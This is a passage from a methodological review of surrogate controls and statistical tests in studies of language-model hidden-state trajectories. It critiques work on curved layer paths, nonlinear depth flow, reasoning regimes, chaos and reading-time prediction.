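Another method splits each coordinate into waves with a Fourier transform, shifts each wave by a random amount that is the same in all coordinates, and adds the waves up. This keeps the covariance and the average similarity of states at any given distance in the text. However, it treats the text as a loop, so the surrogate's first and last states are as close as neighbours. For 100 states with $a=0.9$, the real path would be about three times as direct as its surrogates, even though nothing directs it. The formula with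 $a$ is safer for testing directness.

*Priors in Time* also uses a surrogate for the table of similarities between positions, replacing the similarity of positions $i$ and $j$ with the average over all pairs $|i-j|$ apart. If the original table differs from this surrogate, similarity depends on where in the text two states lie, as well as on the distance between them.

### Surrogates made from text

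Other controls change the text and rerun the model. Replacing the text with random tokens keeps the length and architecture the same, but the model was not trained on such text, so a difference could reflect the unusual input. Shuffling the tokens of a real text at least keeps its vocabulary.

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) shuffles text at two scales. It measures how strongly the states of a generated text vary together with those of the answer that follows, and how much this coupling rises from the most compressed layer to the last one. Over 3,200 responses, the rise was 0.228 larger for the original text than for text with its tokens shuffled (95% interval 0.111 to 0.322). The difference was 0.120 (0.051 to 0.173) when blocks of four tokens were shuffled and each block was left intact. Short phrases therefore explain only about half of the effect of token order.

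Trajectories for two kinds of text can differ just because one text has more common words, since outlier dimensions in the last layer often track how common the predicted token is. A fairer comparison uses passages on another subject with the same mix of common and rare tokens. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026) proposes an alternative, artificial sequences that keep a text's word frequencies and its correlations over long distances.

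*Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) finds that sequences of embedded tokens return to a semantic direction in bursts, with long gaps between them. Two controls, shuffled tokens and an artificial sequence with the same long-range memory, did not reproduce these bursts, so vocabulary and that kind of memory are not enough to explain them.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What a difference from it rules out |
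|---|---|---|
| Real states in random order | Every state | An effect of the cloud of states alone |
| Gaussian noise with matched covariance | Mean and covariance | An effect of a few strong directions alone |
| Noise with matched correlation over time | Also the similarity of neighbours | Slow, undirected fluctuation |
| Random text | Model and length | An effect of the architecture alone |
| Shuffled text | Tokens and length | An effect of the vocabulary alone |
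| Other text with matched token frequencies | Grammar and the mix of common and rare tokens | An effect of word frequency |

### A procedure for testing a claim

1. Choose the statistic and the layer before looking at the results, and write down the simplest explanation that would produce the same finding.
2. Pick a surrogate that keeps everything this explanation needs. If the surrogate also fixes the statistic itself, as shuffling fixes the explained variances, the test cannot find anything.
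3. Treat real and surrogate trajectories identically. This includes fitting the principal components again for each surrogate.
4. Generate $S$ surrogates and count the number $b$ that are at least as extreme as the real value. The p-value is $(1+b)/(S+1)$, so 19 surrogates can give 0.05 at best and 999 can give 0.001.
5. Average over texts in each round, because the tokens of one text are not independent observations.
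6. Run the procedure on artificial data that contain the claimed effect. A negative result means little if the test misses an effect that is there.
7. Report the real value next to the median and range of the surrogates. With enough text, a tiny difference can have a small p-value.

### What five studies compared

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, follow words through the layers. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, does the same with averages for each vocabulary item. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* and *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* follow hidden states along the text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, do both.

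| Study | The path follows | Preparation of the states | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Sipio and colleagues | Layers | None reported | Random directions with the real step lengths |
| Quemy | Layers | Averages over contexts, then 16 components | Fixed Gaussians and synthetic flows |
| *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* | Text, one state per sentence | Small steps removed, then 40 components | Simpler versions of the same model |
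| Jaca and colleagues | Text for dimension, layers for the growth of perturbations | None reported | Random vectors and randomly sampled text |
| *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* | Text, one state per word | None reported | Other predictors of reading time |

### Curved paths through the layers

Di Sipio and colleagues liken attention to gravity and predict that words follow bent paths through the layers. They took one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and recorded its hidden states in thirteen models, most of them relatives of BERT. For each path, they generated 1,000 random paths with the same step lengths but uniformly random directions.

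In the 12-layer BERT, 45 of 1,100 turning angles were more than 10 degrees away from a right angle, compared with none in the random paths. The average length-to-chord ratio was 5.29, versus 3.42 in the random paths. The latter is close to $\sqrt{12}=3.46$, the value for a random walk of 12 steps. The updates of different layers are therefore related. The appendix states that all models differed significantly from the random paths, but in its own table, the ratio for the smallest DeBERTaV3 model was 0.10 lower than in the random paths (p = 1.00). The main results table leaves this model out.

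The evidence for a curved space is weaker. The researchers count angles below 80 degrees as well as angles above 100, so a path that is straighter than chance also counts as curved. In the distilled version of RoBERTa, 193 of 500 angles were below 80 degrees and none were above 100.

They also describe the random paths as a control for anisotropy, but those paths use uniformly distributed directions, while real updates can favour some directions. Random updates spread evenly over about 140 directions, instead of BERT's 768, would give 45 such angles. This would not explain the distilled RoBERTa's surplus of small angles, but an update shared by all words would. Quemy's average paths contain such a shared update, which accounts for a median of 76% of the squared step length. One could test both explanations by subtracting each layer's average update from every word's update and drawing the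 random directions from the covariance of what remains.

In a second experiment, Di Sipio and colleagues measured how the path of "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday" changed when they removed either "river" or "yesterday". Across 50 such cases in BERT, removing the word that settles the meaning moved the path by an average distance of 10.2 per layer, and removing the other word moved it by 4.5. This control is useful, but removing "river" also moves "bank" one position to the left, and BERT adds a different learned vector at each position. Replacing "river" with a neutral word would keep the position fixed.

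### A nonlinear flow through the layers

Quemy tested whether a linear map can describe what a layer does. For each of 25,268 vocabulary items, he averaged the states from which Pythia-160M was about to produce that item, at each of 13 points from the embedding to the last layer. He then fitted rules that predict the next step of these average paths from the current position, and tested them on held-out items. In 16 principal components, a quadratic rule predicted the steps better than a linear one at all twelve transitions between layers.

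Quemy's fixed-Gaussian nulls predict the same distribution of steps for every item, whatever its current state. The strongest null, which includes the correlations between coordinates, scored better than the linear map at six of the twelve transitions and better than a more flexible rule, based on each item's 64 nearest neighbours, at four. The two rules scored worse there because they treated the errors in different coordinates as independent. When Quemy included the correlations in both rules, the flexible rule scored better than the linear one at all twelve transitions. A trajectory model can therefore score better or worse than another because of its noise term, whatever it assumes about the movement.

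Quemy's most informative control is a synthetic flow that is exactly linear in all 768 coordinates, built by applying a linear map to the real states and adding errors borrowed from other items. In 16 components, the quadratic rule still beat the linear rule at all twelve transitions, with 88% of the advantage it had on the real data. When he replaced the real cloud of states with a Gaussian cloud of the same mean and covariance, the quadratic rule never beat the linear one. Most of the apparent nonlinearity thus comes from projecting a non-Gaussian cloud onto 16 components. In the full space, a nonlinear rule explained only 0.8 to 3.3 percentage points more of the variance in the average paths' steps. Averaging hides the individual states, for which about 17% of the step was nonlinear.

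He also tested the idea that layers push states towards denser regions. On average, steps aligned with the direction of rising density no more than randomly paired steps did (a difference of −0.008). The same test gave about 0.90 on artificial data built to make the idea true, so this negative result is credible.

The averages for rare items are noisy. Quemy split each item's occurrences into two random halves and compared their averages in the last layer. For an item with five occurrences, the minimum he allowed, the noise was 40% of the typical distance between items. It was 21% for ten to a hundred occurrences and 2% above a thousand. Each item counts equally in the fit, and most items in a vocabulary are rare, so noisy paths strongly influence it.

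Every point on a rare item's path comes from the same few contexts, so its noise persists from layer to layer. When Quemy simulated surrogate paths with fresh noise at every step, their spread in the middle layers was 0.53 times that of the real paths. When each surrogate kept one real item's errors throughout, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real one, except at the final step.

### Four modes of reasoning

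*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* models a chain of reasoning as a process that switches between four regimes, each with its own typical movement. It uses about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight models. The researchers removed steps of length 10 or less (in normalized units), which they regarded as jitter, and kept 40 principal components containing about half the variance.

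A single linear rule predicted the next state with an $R^2$ of 0.51, and the four-regime model reached 0.68. In a separate comparison, the full model reached 0.74, a one-regime version 0.58, and a version in which the movement did not depend on the current state 0.35. The full model did better than its simpler versions, but neither comparison used surrogate trajectories.

The figure of 0.51 could arise without any reasoning process. If it is the share of the next state's variance that is explained, a stationary process with $a=0.71$ gives about the same value. If it is the share of the step's variance, even unrelated states give 0.5, because the best prediction is then a return to the mean, which leaves an error variance of $V$ out of a step variance of $2V$.

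The gain from 0.51 to 0.68 might also come from leakage of information from later states. The prediction formula uses the probability of each regime given the states so far, but the researchers report computing it with forward-backward inference, which normally uses later states too. If it did here, the regime probabilities would contain information about the step they help to predict.

The four regimes come from clusters in the errors of the linear rule. Filtering out short steps can create clusters, just as cutting the middle out of a bell curve leaves two humps. Sentences also end in different tokens, and last-layer states depend strongly on the next token, so the clusters could separate full stops from line breaks. Running the whole procedure, including the filter, on noise with the same correlation over time as the data would show how many regimes the procedure produces when there are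 none.

The researchers also exposed two language models to misleading prompts and predicted whether they would end up endorsing a false claim. For Llama-2-70B, the switching model was right in 88% of cases and a linear model in 55%. Endorsement is better evidence than the clusters because it was measured by asking the language model a separate question. But only some of the dialogues contained misleading prompts, so a predictor given only that information might also do well.

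### Chaos in the last layer

Jaca and colleagues looked for signs of chaos in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One of their measures is the correlation dimension. It starts from the share $C(\varepsilon)$ of pairs of states that are closer than a distance $\varepsilon$, and asks how fast this share grows:

$$C(\varepsilon)\sim\varepsilon^{D_2}$$

A low $D_2$ suggests that the path stays on a set with few dimensions. States after the first layer behaved much like random vectors, while states after the last layer gave a pattern that the researchers consider consistent with low-dimensional chaos.

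Random vectors are too weak a comparison for this claim, because a random walk also has a low correlation dimension. Squared distance in a random walk grows in proportion to the number of steps, so with steps of length 1, the pairs of states closer than $\varepsilon$ are those fewer than $\varepsilon^2$ steps apart. These are about $2\varepsilon^2/N$ of all pairs in a walk of $N$ states, so the correlation dimension is 2 regardless of how many coordinates the states have. The usual remedy is to leave out pairs that are close in time, but the formula in *Chaos in reason* includes every pair. A few rogue dimensions that dominate all distances would also lower the correlation dimension. Comparing the trajectories with noise that has the same covariance and correlation over time would test these explanations.

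The researchers also compared greedy generation with random sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Sampling disrupted the pattern in the last layer and left the first layer mostly unchanged, which they interpret as randomness suppressing chaos. But greedy text also repeats itself more than sampled text, and repeated phrases bring the states back to almost the same points. Their plots show regular grids where the model wrote lists with a repeated template.

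Their finding about sensitivity is stronger because it comes from an intervention. They added random vectors of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings, which is about the size of the model's rounding errors. In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text until one token differed, and then their states quickly moved apart. The distance between states did not grow smoothly, so the researchers could not reliably estimate the exponential growth rate that defines chaos.

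Experiments that limited attention to a window of recent tokens support the explanation that attention carries the disturbance forward. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With windows of intermediate size, identical new tokens eventually filled the window and pushed out the altered prompt, so the texts again stayed the same. With large windows, the texts diverged after a delay. The trajectories through the text came from this model only.

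### Predicting something outside the model

In a second kind of test, researchers check whether a trajectory predicts something measured independently, such as human reading times. Spike tokens cannot affect how fast people read, so a successful prediction is harder to dismiss as an artifact, though a confound can still affect both the trajectory and the measurement. Sun, Dong and colleagues report that the geometry of the later reasoning steps predicts whether the final answer will be correct before the model gives it. Difficult problems tend to produce longer answers and more errors, so such a predictor has to outperform one that uses only answer length.

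*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* compares reading times with an extrapolation error. For each word, it fits a straight line to the hidden states of the three preceding words, extends the line by one step and measures the distance to the word's actual state. This error had a correlation of only 0.044 with surprisal, the standard measure of how unexpected a word is. Across ten stories and 181 readers, compared with unsurprising words with a low error, unsurprising words with a high error took about 0.8% longer to read and surprising words with a low error took about 4% longer.

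The effect is small but appeared in GPT-2 and Pythia models after correction for word length, position, frequency and the previous reading time. Results were less consistent when the analysis controlled for step length. In GPT-2, long steps went with faster reading and high errors with slower reading, but in Pythia both went with slower reading. In a separate set of 24 deliberately misleading sentences, the effect weakened when the analysis allowed each sentence its own average reading time.

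The interpretation as a departure from a path is less secure. If states are unrelated, 70% of the expected squared error comes from the three preceding states and only 30% from the current one. The study's own measure of direction suggests that the middle layer is close to this case. It takes the absolute cosine between the fitted line and the next step, and compares it with 0.029 for random vectors. For a stationary process, the cosine without the absolute value is

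$$-\tfrac12\sqrt{(1-a)(1-a^2)}$$

With $a=0.2$, this is −0.44, and −0.09 one step later. The measured absolute values in the middle layer of GPT-2 were 0.44 and 0.10. Mostly unrelated states falling back towards their mean therefore produce the high first value that the study interprets as local continuity.

A researcher could combine the two kinds of test by replacing the three preceding states with random states from the same story and recomputing the error. If the new error still predicted reading times equally well, the effect would come from the current word's state, not the path that led to it.
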